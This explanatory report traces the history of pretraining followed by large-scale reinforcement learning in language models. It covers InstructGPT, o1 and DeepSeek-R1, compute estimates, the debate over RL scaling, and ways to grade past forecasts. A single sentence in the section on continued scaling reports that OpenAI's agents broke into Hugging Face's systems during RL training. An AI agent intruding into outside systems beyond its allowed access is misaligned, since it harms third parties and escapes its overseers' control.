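# Who foresaw pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning before 2022

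## How today's models are trained: pretraining, then reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks, which their developers train in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict parts of a very large body of unlabelled data, mostly text from web pages and books. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the network writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In this report, "the hybrid path" means pretraining followed by large-scale RL on the same network.

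Between 2022 and 2025, the leading developers settled on pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Some researchers had described parts of this method years earlier, while others had favored different approaches. Judging either group's foresight requires knowing fairly precisely what the two stages do and how large the second has become.

### Pretraining

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI published in 2020, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Take a passage x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and a network with parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside it (GPT-3 has 175 billion). Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, write the aim of pretraining like this:

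maximise over θ: Σₓ Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

P is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The inner sum runs over the tokens in a passage and the outer one over the passages in the corpus. Developers usually flip the sign and train the network to minimize the result, called the loss. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the network gave it a 50% chance and 4.6 if the network gave it a 1% chance. An untrained network, which spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, starts near 10.8. For each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to all the parameters would improve the score fastest. It then moves the parameters a little in that direction.

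Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer to every prediction. Researchers now call this self-supervised learning, but before about 2019 they more often called it unsupervised or predictive learning, so a search of the older literature for "pretraining" alone will miss a good deal of relevant work.

A pretrained network is good at continuing documents, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, since web pages often do. Developers therefore fine-tune the network, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. The simplest version keeps the next-token objective but replaces the corpus with a few thousand examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained network is also a kind of fine-tuning, and many papers from before 2022 call it that.

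### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the data come from the network. It samples an answer x, something outside the network assigns that answer a reward R(x), and the aim is to raise the average:

maximise over θ: J(θ) = E[R(x)], with x drawn from P(x; θ)

E is the expected value, the average over everything the network might have written. The reward can come from human judgements, usually through a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would judge an output. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A checkable reward comes instead from a program, such as a unit test, a proof checker or a comparison with a known answer.

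Training needs a gradient again, and here there is an obstacle: a unit test has no slope. It passes or fails, and nothing in it indicates which small change to the parameters would have helped. The way round this is a piece of algebra. Since the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P,

∇J(θ) = Σₓ R(x) ∇P(x; θ) = Σₓ P(x; θ) R(x) ∇log P(x; θ) = E[R(x) ∇log P(x; θ)]

The last expression is the basic policy-gradient formula (a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions). It requires the slope of only the network's own probabilities, because the reward enters as a plain number. The method samples some answers, scores them, and shifts the parameters so that each sampled answer becomes more likely in proportion to its score. Ronald Williams published it in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. In practice, engineers subtract the average reward from R(x), so that worse-than-average answers become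 less likely, and they limit how far any one update can move the network. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used to train its first instruction-following models, does both.

Both stages use the same term, ∇log P, the gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to a text. Pretraining computes it on text that people wrote and weights all of that text equally, while reinforcement learning computes it on text that the network wrote and weights each text by how well it scored.

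### Why developers combine them

The formula can't improve the model when every sampled answer earns a reward of zero, because every term in the average is then zero and the parameters don't change.

An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token about the same probability. If a question has one correct answer, ten tokens long, the network produces it with probability (1/50,000)¹⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷. A machine that had sampled a billion answers every second since the Big Bang would have less than one chance in 10²⁰ of having found it. Reinforcement learning from scratch, meaning from random weights, would almost certainly never get a reward on this question. If pretraining raises the probability of the correct answer to 1%, an increase of 45 orders of magnitude, the network earns a reward about once in 100 tries. This requires an average probability of only about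 63% per token. A batch of a thousand samples then contains about ten correct answers, and reinforcement learning makes those answers more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.

Real tasks are often easier than this one. A question may have many acceptable answers, but even with a billion of them, the untrained network would have only about a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of producing one. If the answer is a single token, random guessing finds it once in 50,000 tries, so the network could learn from reward alone, but such a task hardly involves language.

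Han and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning from scratch is infeasible over a natural-language vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, but they still want to do away with next-token pretraining. They worry that a network trained to imitate human text settles into shallow patterns that later reward cannot undo. They point to Go, where AlphaZero learned from reward alone and overtook AlphaGo, which had started from human games. They propose beginning with artificial tasks that use very few symbols, so that random guesses sometimes succeed, and enlarging the vocabulary step by step. With ten symbols and a three-symbol answer, a random network succeeds once in a thousand tries. To test the idea, they trained two agents on a small 9×9 Go board, one from the games of 100 top players followed by reward and one from reward alone. They report that starting from the players' games held the first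 agent back.

Go is a favourable case for them, however. A player on that board never has more than 82 moves to choose from, and somebody wins every game, so even two random players generate a useful reward each time. Language has neither advantage. Their other experiment is, if anything, some evidence for the second stage of the usual recipe, reinforcement learning. They asked six models to write small programs in two obscure programming languages. In one language, o1, the only model with extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning, printed two-letter words correctly in 64 to 71% of cases, while none of the others got past 13%. In the second language o1 had no such lead, and it did not manage the harder tasks in either. A curriculum that leads from toy symbols to general language by reward alone may exist, but the leading developers did not build their models that way.

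### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI put the combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning into a product in January 2022 with InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned the network on these answers. The contractors then ranked the network's outputs on another 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings and used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train the network to score well on it. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, so one network learned from reward across many tasks, such as question answering, summaries, dialogue and story-writing.

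The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. At equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a helpful prompt with examples. This small group had also supplied the training data, but a second group of contractors, who had no part in the training, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The gain was mostly in usefulness. Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse on some standard language tests, and the team repaired most of the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining updates back in.

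OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had trained it in much the same way, but started from a newer base model and included conversations in the training data.

For the next two years reinforcement learning mainly shaped how models behaved. That changed on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely known reasoning models, which are language models that have learned by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The rewards came largely from problems whose answers a program can check. On science and mathematics tests o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, attributes the improvement to the new kind of training rather than to much more training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. On Epoch AI's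 index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, and a variant called R1-Zero. Despite its name, R1-Zero was pretrained. DeepSeek skipped the stage of imitating human-written reasoning and applied reinforcement learning directly to its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3, using rewards computed by a program. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during that training. The pretrained model could already solve about one in six of these problems, so reinforcement learning had correct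 answers to reward from the first batch.

### How much computing goes to the second stage

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. It is often measured in petaflop/s-days, each about 10²⁰ operations. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

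Most figures for the compute that reasoning models use in reinforcement learning are outsiders' estimates, and they vary in quality. The best collection is Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from 2025. Its most reliable estimate is for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, because Nvidia disclosed that the reinforcement learning took 140,000 H100 chip-hours. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, which gives roughly 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Meta used to pretrain the underlying Llama model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI multiplied the published numbers of training steps, problems and attempts by an average answer length read off a graph, and got less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is much higher. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that its reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens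 and used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. That cost around a million dollars, which Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* compares with the tens of millions that leading laboratories often spend on pretraining one model.

The two small shares are poor guides to the frontier because Nvidia and Microsoft first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by stronger models. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini. Other companies had already done much of the compute-intensive exploration when they trained those stronger models.

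At the launch of o3 in April 2025, OpenAI showed a chart on which o3 had ten times the training compute of o1. The presenters did not specify whether they meant total training compute or only the compute used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI concludes that it was almost certainly reinforcement learning alone, because the earliest point on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores about 25% on AIME, which would be implausible for a model with so little total training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending on the reinforcement learning stage was "small for all players" and that companies were hurrying to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. He knew Anthropic's figures but was presumably guessing about the other companies.

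Reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, but the amount was growing tenfold every few months. Epoch AI expected it to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, after which it could grow only as fast as total training compute, around fourfold a year. Elon Musk's xAI was the first developer to claim that reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a bar chart showing equal compute for the two. Toby Ord interprets the chart the same way in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, and in October 2025 he judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Ord was judging from outside these companies, and xAI made the chart to present its own product.

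The clearest claim from 2026 is about a specialised coding model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing and technology firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that its coding model Composer 1.5 had used more compute on reinforcement learning than its base model had used on pretraining. Digital Applied asserts that the same is true at the frontier laboratories in general, but one such model cannot establish this. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in the industry newsletter article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, agree about the direction and describe the laboratories as focused above all on scaling compute for reinforcement learning.

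Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, because the network spends most of its time writing answers one token after another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining gets 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning they assume 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. On those assumptions an operation costs between two and seven times as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so reinforcement learning's share of FLOP understates its share of spending. They also estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These percentages don't show how much of the rest was reinforcement learning,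 and a company that tries out hundreds of training tasks before the final run could spend far more on reinforcement learning than that run would suggest.

### The dispute over scaling

The same post by Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, started the main public argument about whether the second stage can keep growing usefully. He began with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the AIME score against compute on a logarithmic axis spanning a factor of about 100. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies the compute used for inference, letting the finished model write longer reasoning. A hundred times more inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, half the slope. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.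 The o3 chart seemed to confirm this, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000.

Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier studies had found that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it needs a millionfold increase to match what pretraining used to deliver with a hundredfold increase, which is the step from one GPT generation to the next. The gains had still been cheap because reinforcement learning started from a tiny base. When it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times more of it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost. Once the two stages cost the same, ten times more raises the total from 2 to 11 times. Ord expected one more cheap jump, but a month later, in *How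 Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two".

Readers disputed several points in the comments on *How well does RL scale?*, the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong. One argued that Ord had compared the wrong things, because more inference helps only up to a ceiling and the purpose of reinforcement learning is to raise that ceiling. The reader said nobody expects a version of Grok 4 without reinforcement learning to match the finished model just by thinking a hundred times longer. Ord largely agreed, and said his claim was that most of the benefit comes through longer reasoning, so the developer pays once in training and again every time somebody uses the model.

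A second reader, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, found a problem with this explanation. Ord had said the slope was shallow because reinforcement learning extracts less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as next-token prediction. But if one method needs a constant c times as much compute as another, its score goes as log(C/c), which is log C minus a constant, so on a logarithmic axis its line moves sideways and keeps its slope. The line gets shallower only if the inefficiency grows during training. Jacob suggested that it does, partly because harder problems need longer answers and each answer may still earn only a single reward at the end. Ord accepted the correction and roughly estimated the effect. In DeepSeek's training, the length of answers grew about in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute C then grows as the square of the number of steps, so the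 number of steps grows as √C. Since log √C is half of log C, the slope halves, which explains part of the difference from pretraining. Jacob guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, where Ord had said three, and noted that developers could keep answers short if compute became the bottleneck.

In a third reply, a reader argued that natural text is running out, and estimated that pretraining would exhaust it at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The reader added that developers can keep inventing tasks with checkable rewards, and that some skills can be learned only from such tasks. Reinforcement learning might therefore take most of the compute even if it is less efficient than pretraining.

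Epoch AI gave the most detailed answer to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer reasoning. But it doubts the factor of 10,000, which is based on slopes read from a handful of points in one company's charts, and cites a study in which a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. It also finds that the price of any fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so the extra cost of long reasoning does not last.

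Ord's measurements hold for the models he measured, but his extrapolation by six orders of magnitude is weaker. The millionfold figure comes from multiplying two rough exchange rates, and a better algorithm or set of tasks could change either one. There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning improves the network itself. Ord acknowledges in another essay that reasoning models outscore their base models on mathematics and science even with long reasoning switched off. Epoch AI's capability index had shown no slowdown by September 2026, but this is weak evidence against Ord, because he had allowed for another jump or two and the index cannot separate the contribution of reinforcement learning from that of larger base models or longer reasoning.

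Meanwhile, the developers kept scaling. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned frontier RL run until 28 August. By then OpenAI was planning, delaying and restarting reinforcement learning as an undertaking in its own right, whereas four years earlier it had been a small addition to GPT-3.

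## What counts as having foreseen it

The method behind today's models combines several developments, and a person could have foreseen some of them and missed the rest. For example, someone might have expected language models to learn from human ratings without expecting reinforcement learning to use as much computing as pretraining. The table divides the hybrid path into six claims so that a grader can mark each one separately.

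| Claim | What the author had to state |
|---|---|
| Order | Developers train a network to predict a large body of unlabelled data, then train the same network by reward. |
| Human reward | The reward comes from people's judgements of the network's outputs, directly or through a reward model. |
| Checkable reward | A program computes the reward, and the network writes out its reasoning in words before the program checks the answer. |
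| Breadth | One network learns from reward on many different kinds of task. |
| Scale | The reward stage takes at least a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and it makes the network able to solve harder problems as well as making it more helpful or polite. |
| Consequence | This training leads to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by a stated date or with a stated probability. |

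The order claim requires the same network to go through pretraining and then reinforcement learning, so a design in which one network predicts the world and another learns to act doesn't meet it. The checkable reward claim requires both a reward that a computer can calculate and reasoning in words, because a chess program that learns by playing has always had such a reward but doesn't reason in words.

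The threshold of a tenth in the scale claim is arbitrary, but it separates the known cases sensibly. InstructGPT falls well below it, and reinforcement learning mostly made that model more useful. DeepSeek-R1 is above it, by Epoch AI's estimate, and reinforcement learning greatly raised its scores in competition mathematics. An author need not have named a ratio. A plain statement that reinforcement learning would use a large part of the computing and teach new abilities is enough.

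A grader can't yet mark anyone right on the consequence claim, because AI has not changed the world on that scale. They can still record who made the claim and the date each person gave.

### Building, explaining and forecasting

People are credited with foresight for three different achievements: building a small system of this kind, giving a reason why the approach should work, and forecasting that it will beat the alternatives.

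Building a small system shows that a method works on one task at one size, which an essay cannot do. But the system is poor evidence of what its builders expected, because research groups try many methods and can publish a good result without believing that the method will become the dominant one.

A reason for expecting pretraining followed by reinforcement learning deserves credit if it turned out to explain the method's success. One such reason is that an untrained network would almost never earn a reward, which anybody could have worked out decades ago. A researcher who recommended pretraining only because it would reduce the need for labelled examples was right about the method but missed this explanation. The argument counts only against reinforcement learning from scratch, so somebody who accepted it could still have expected developers to stop after pretraining.

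Forecasting that the hybrid path will win includes forecasting that its rivals won't. It doesn't require a theory, since a person can forecast well by extending a trend or by luck. Forecasting is the only one of the three achievements that a scoring rule can measure, and a forecast can be scored only if its wording is checkable.

### Wording that somebody can check

To count as foresight, a forecast must usually at least pass the clairvoyance test, which means that a clairvoyant could call it true or false without asking what its author meant. Decision analysts imagine a clairvoyant who can answer any unambiguous question of fact, including facts about the future, but who gives no advice. In the example in *Decision Flexibility* (2013), a gambler can ask him how the next coin will land, but not whether to bet on horses instead.

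"Reinforcement learning will be important for AI" is too vague to count, because it doesn't specify how important, or for what. This invented forecast is more precise: "On 31 December 2025, the language model with the highest AIME score will be one whose developer pretrained it on text and then trained it on rewards that a program computed." But it doesn't specify what happens if two models tie for the top score. The checklist in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), written for an AI agent that vets tournament questions, covers such technicalities. It also requires defined terms, a year and time zone for every date, and exact thresholds that distinguish "over 50%" from "at least 50%".

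Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for forecasts of ten years or more that he could grade, but many were too vague, gave no level of confidence and had no baseline for comparison. For example, forecasters in 1964 expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. He made an exception for vague forecasts that came true on every reasonable reading, which is useful for grading essays and talks about AI. A researcher who wrote that machines would "learn from people" might have meant copying them, talking to them or being rated by them, so the phrase alone would not be enough to credit the researcher with the human reward claim.

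Hedged wording causes a similar problem. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. They also describe how forecasters in trouble defend themselves by claiming that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Anyone who backed a rival to the hybrid path can make either claim, and the second has no deadline by which it could be proved wrong.

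Precise questions tend to be small, though. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but a tournament can ask only about a particular naval clash or defence budget. He proposed breaking the big question into a cluster of small ones, and the six claims follow that approach. Margaret Levi, who was in the audience, objected that the small events might not add up to the big one. Tetlock agreed, and said they only shift the odds. The same caution applies to adding up marks across the six claims. Someone who got order, human reward and breadth right but thought the reward stage would always stay small would have expected something like ChatGPT and been surprised by o1.

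### Measuring a forecast in bits

Once a forecast is precise, its value depends on how far it departed from what other people already thought. The logarithmic rule measures this. If a forecaster gave probability p to what actually happened, and a well-informed neutral observer gave it q, the forecaster's score is

log₂(p / q)

The unit is the bit, and each bit stands for a factor of two. The following forecasts and percentages are invented.

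| Invented forecast | Forecaster | Neutral observer | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hybrid path will become the leading method | 45% | 15% | +1.58 | −0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning will play some role | 90% | 85% | +0.08 | −0.58 |

The forecaster who gave the hybrid path 45% thought it less likely than not, but still scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, because 45% is three times the neutral observer's probability. The second forecaster was twice as confident and also right, but scores about a twentieth as much. If reinforcement learning had played no role, the second forecaster would have lost nearly as much as the first would have lost if the hybrid path had not happened.

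The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose the bold forecaster believed 45% but announced 90% to look decisive. The score would be +2.58 bits if the hybrid path won and −3.09 if it lost, an average loss of about half a bit by the forecaster's own estimate. Announcing 45% would give an average gain of about 0.37 bits. Tetlock told his audience that under some scoring rules that reward honesty, a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong never recovers. The logarithmic rule is one of them, because the score for that mistake is minus infinity. The Brier score, which Tetlock's tournaments used, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so the worst possible penalty is 1.

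When the rule is applied to old statements about AI, its weakest input is q, the neutral probability. If nobody asked a neutral panel in 2021 how likely the hybrid path was, a grader has to estimate q from what specialists were writing at the time. The score depends heavily on that estimate. A 45% forecast scores 3.2 bits if q was 5%, but only 0.6 if it was 30%. Often p, the forecaster's own probability, is missing as well. One success is also weak evidence of skill, since 1.6 bits only triples the odds that the forecaster's view was better than the neutral one. Checking calibration, meaning whether a person's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, takes dozens of such forecasts. The logarithmic rule is therefore mostly useful here for ranking statements and for showing how little credit a safe one deserves.

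### How graders have marked old predictions

When predictions lack probabilities, graders have instead rated how hard each one was. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, describes the largest such exercise relevant to technology in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had the research firm Arb collect predictions from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

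Leaving aside ambiguous cases, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov was right 48% of the time and Clarke 58%, but Heinlein got only one of 17 right. Several of his correct predictions were easy ones, such as the absence of time travel, so his overall hit rate hides how much worse he did than Asimov on difficult predictions.

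Karnofsky concluded that the writers' record was "fine" but admitted that he had no clear benchmark. He also had a reason to be lenient, because he was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. Still, he chose the writers because their fiction was famous, rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) applied Arb's scheme to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, which imagined each year from 2022 to 2026. Of 35 predictions for the first three years, the grader marked 19 right, 9 ambiguous and 7 wrong. The share marked right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and at least one of the predictions, "the hype is building", is too vague to pass the clairvoyant test.

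Another flaw in the scheme is that it gives no extra penalty for wild predictions. The grader scored each prediction 0, 1 or 2 for correctness and multiplied that by its difficulty, so a wrong prediction scored zero whether it was cautious or wild. Under the logarithmic rule, a confident forecast that fails loses more points than a hesitant one.

### Hindsight and selection

A grader who knows the outcome tends to give hard forecasts too little credit, because the outcome now seems obvious, and vague forecasts too much, because old sentences now seem to describe it. Tetlock and colleagues report hindsight bias and overconfidence among the 284 experts who made some 29,000 predictions for Tetlock's study of political judgement, and professional standing is no protection against either. One remedy is to fix the standard before reading the evidence, which is the purpose of the table of claims.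 *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades the predictions in a well-known essay on AI from June 2024, goes further and lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

Selection bias is harder to correct. Suppose a thousand researchers each wrote a few speculative paragraphs about the future of AI, and each had a 1% chance of describing the hybrid path by luck. About ten would now appear to have foreseen it, and nobody would quote the other 990. Muehlhauser noticed that people debating long-range forecasting rely on hand-picked examples, with one side citing successes and the other citing failures. In the forum thread *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a reader warned the people planning a tool for grading AI forecasts against comparing mainly "people who are famous for scaling predictions", and named the critic Gary Marcus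 and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern.

Searching for people who foresaw pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning means starting from the outcome, so we can't use the results to estimate how common such foresight was. We can check what else each person predicted at the time, including failed predictions, and look at people who had good reasons for expecting a different path.

### Four hard cases

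Scenarios are hard to grade because the people who write them often call them unlikely. A writer may think each statement in a scenario is probable but the whole is improbable. If someone gives each of the six claims a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.6⁶, a little under 5%. If a neutral observer also assumed the earlier claims held but gave each one 30%, the whole would come to 0.07%. If all six came true, the writer would score six bits better than the observer, despite having called the scenario unlikely.

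Kokotajlo took a similar view of his scenario. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he calls it his best guess at how each year might continue, and says he wasn't confident that every detail would happen. The fair way to grade a scenario is statement by statement, using whatever the author wrote about confidence. If the author wrote only that something was "unlikely", the description and the reasons can earn credit, but the forecast can't. The same applies to Ajeya Cotra's 2022 scenario, in which a company uses rewards to train one model on many kinds of work.

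A recipe offered as an illustration counts for less as a forecast. An author who writes that one could, for example, pretrain a language model and then fine-tune it with rewards shows that the idea was available, and any accompanying argument counts as a reason. But "could" is compatible with almost any probability. If the same author returned to the recipe in later papers, or spent a large budget on it, a grader could fairly treat it as something the author expected.

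Private memos bring back the selection problem, because a company can have many of them and release only the one that came true. A memo is stronger evidence when someone outside the company can confirm its date, and when the company releases it together with others that proved wrong. A memo may also be a plan. If a lab's managers decide to build something and then build it, they deserve credit for the choice and the work, but the memo shows foresight only to the extent that they expected the result to beat what others were building.

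Finally, a forecaster may have listed many paths, including the right one. If the list had ten entries in no order of preference, the natural reading is 10% each. Against the invented neutral figure of 15%, that scores −0.58 bits, so the list was less informative about the hybrid path than the neutral view. A forecaster who ranked the hybrid path first should score much better.

### The two cut-off dates

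The main cut-off is 1 January 2022. OpenAI made InstructGPT a product that month, and ChatGPT made the method famous eleven months later. An author writing before the cut-off could earn credit for any of the six claims, but the amount could vary. Researchers had built small systems of this kind by 2021, so describing the order of the two stages took less foresight then than in 2016. In the logarithmic rule, q rose each time somebody published a working example.

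The later cut-off is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Between the two cut-offs, developers routinely used human ratings to train general chat assistants, so an author who described order, human reward or breadth was describing existing practice. An author could still foresee checkable reward, scale and consequence. Cotra's 2022 scenario falls in this period. So does *Situational Awareness*, the essay graded in the 2026 scorecard, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published three months before o1 and which predicted AGI (human-level general AI) by 2027.

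Predictions from people inside the labs need more careful judgment in these years. OpenAI's staff knew about o1 before the public did, so an employee who hinted in mid-2024 that reinforcement learning would soon teach models to reason may have been describing a model that already existed.

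## Systems that learned from data first and from reward second, 2015 to 2021

A forecast deserves credit only for what specialists did not already expect. By 2017, specialists had seen several systems that learned from data first and from reward second. Each did a narrow job, such as translating sentences, writing melodies or playing Go. Their builders presented the combination as a solution to a technical problem, and in their papers they did not propose training one very large network this way to do many kinds of work.

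### Rewarding whole sentences

In 2015, programs that translated or summarised text learned by predicting the next word, much as language models do, but from paired data, such as German sentences with their English translations. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out two faults in this method. First, the network always continued a correct sentence during training but had to continue its own in use, so an early mistake led to others. Second, researchers judged the finished program by a score for its whole output, which next-word training did not optimise. For translation the usual score was BLEU, which measures how many of the program's short word sequences also occur in a human translation, and for summaries it was ROUGE, which measures how many of the word pairs in a human summary the program reproduces.

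The Facebook team used these scores as the reward. Its algorithm, MIXER, begins with ordinary next-word training. The network then writes the last two or three words of each sentence itself, and the policy-gradient method REINFORCE trains it on those words according to the score, while next-word training continues on the earlier ones. The part the network writes grows by two or three words at a time until it covers the whole sentence and the network learns from reward alone. Compared with next-word training alone, MIXER raised the score for headlines from 13.0 to 16.2, for translations from 17.7 to 20.7 and for image captions from 27.8 to 29.2.

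Ranzato and colleagues also explained why the data stage had to come first. A random network must choose among roughly 10,000 words at every step of a sentence 10 to 30 words long, and the team never got reinforcement learning to work from there in a reasonable time. After next-word training, the network was in effect choosing among about 50 words. This is the main reason developers still pretrain before they apply rewards, so the paper deserves credit for the explanation as well as the system. Ranzato and colleagues claimed that the method would work with any model and any reward, but they had text-generation tools in mind. They also found that rewarding their next-word summariser for ROUGE raised its ROUGE score but cut its BLEU score from 8.2 to 5.8.

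*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network that learned English–French translation from 36 million sentence pairs in about six days on 96 graphics processors. Google's team then refined the network with a reward for overlap with the human translation. They sampled 15 translations of each sentence, subtracted the average reward, and kept a small weight on the original objective to stabilise training. The refinement took about three more days. If it ran on the same machines, it used about half as much computing as the first stage, compared with under 2% for InstructGPT more than five years later.

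The extra computing helped very little. The BLEU score rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for French and fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60, for German. Google also asked people to rate 500 French translations from 0 to 6. The version trained without reward averaged 4.46, the version trained with it 4.44, and the human translations 4.82. The team suspected that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too slight for raters to notice, or that BLEU was a poor proxy for quality. It left the reward stage out of its experiments on Google's own translation data. The paper describes reinforcement learning as an optional finishing step, and an engineer who read it in 2016 had good reason to agree. Using a large share of compute for reinforcement learning doesn't satisfy the scale claim unless the network also learns to solve harder problems.

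### Staying close to the pretrained network

In both of these systems, the training examples were labelled with the right answers. The music system in *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) is closer to modern pretraining, because its network learned to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered and repeated the same note far too often. The team, mostly at Google Brain, then turned rules from a composition textbook into a reward and continued training with it. The rules favoured staying in key, repeating short motifs and avoiding long runs of one note.

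Jaques and colleagues knew that these rules were an incomplete description of good music, so they didn't want the reward to overwrite what the network had learned from real songs. Earlier work, including that of Ranzato and colleagues, had used the data stage mainly to give reinforcement learning a good start. Sequence Tutor kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalised drift away from it:

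maximise over q: E[r(x)]/c − KL(q‖p), with x drawn from q

Here x is a melody, r(x) is its reward, p(x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives it, q(x) is the probability that the network in training gives it, and c is a constant that sets how much the reward counts. The penalty KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over the melodies that the network writes. It is zero when the two networks agree and grows when the new one favours melodies that the old one considered unlikely. If training could find the exact optimum, it would be

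q(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)/c) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward therefore reweights what the network already knew. With c = 0.5, the value that the team preferred, one extra point of reward makes a melody e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the others. A melody to which the pretrained network gives no probability at all stays impossible, however high its reward.

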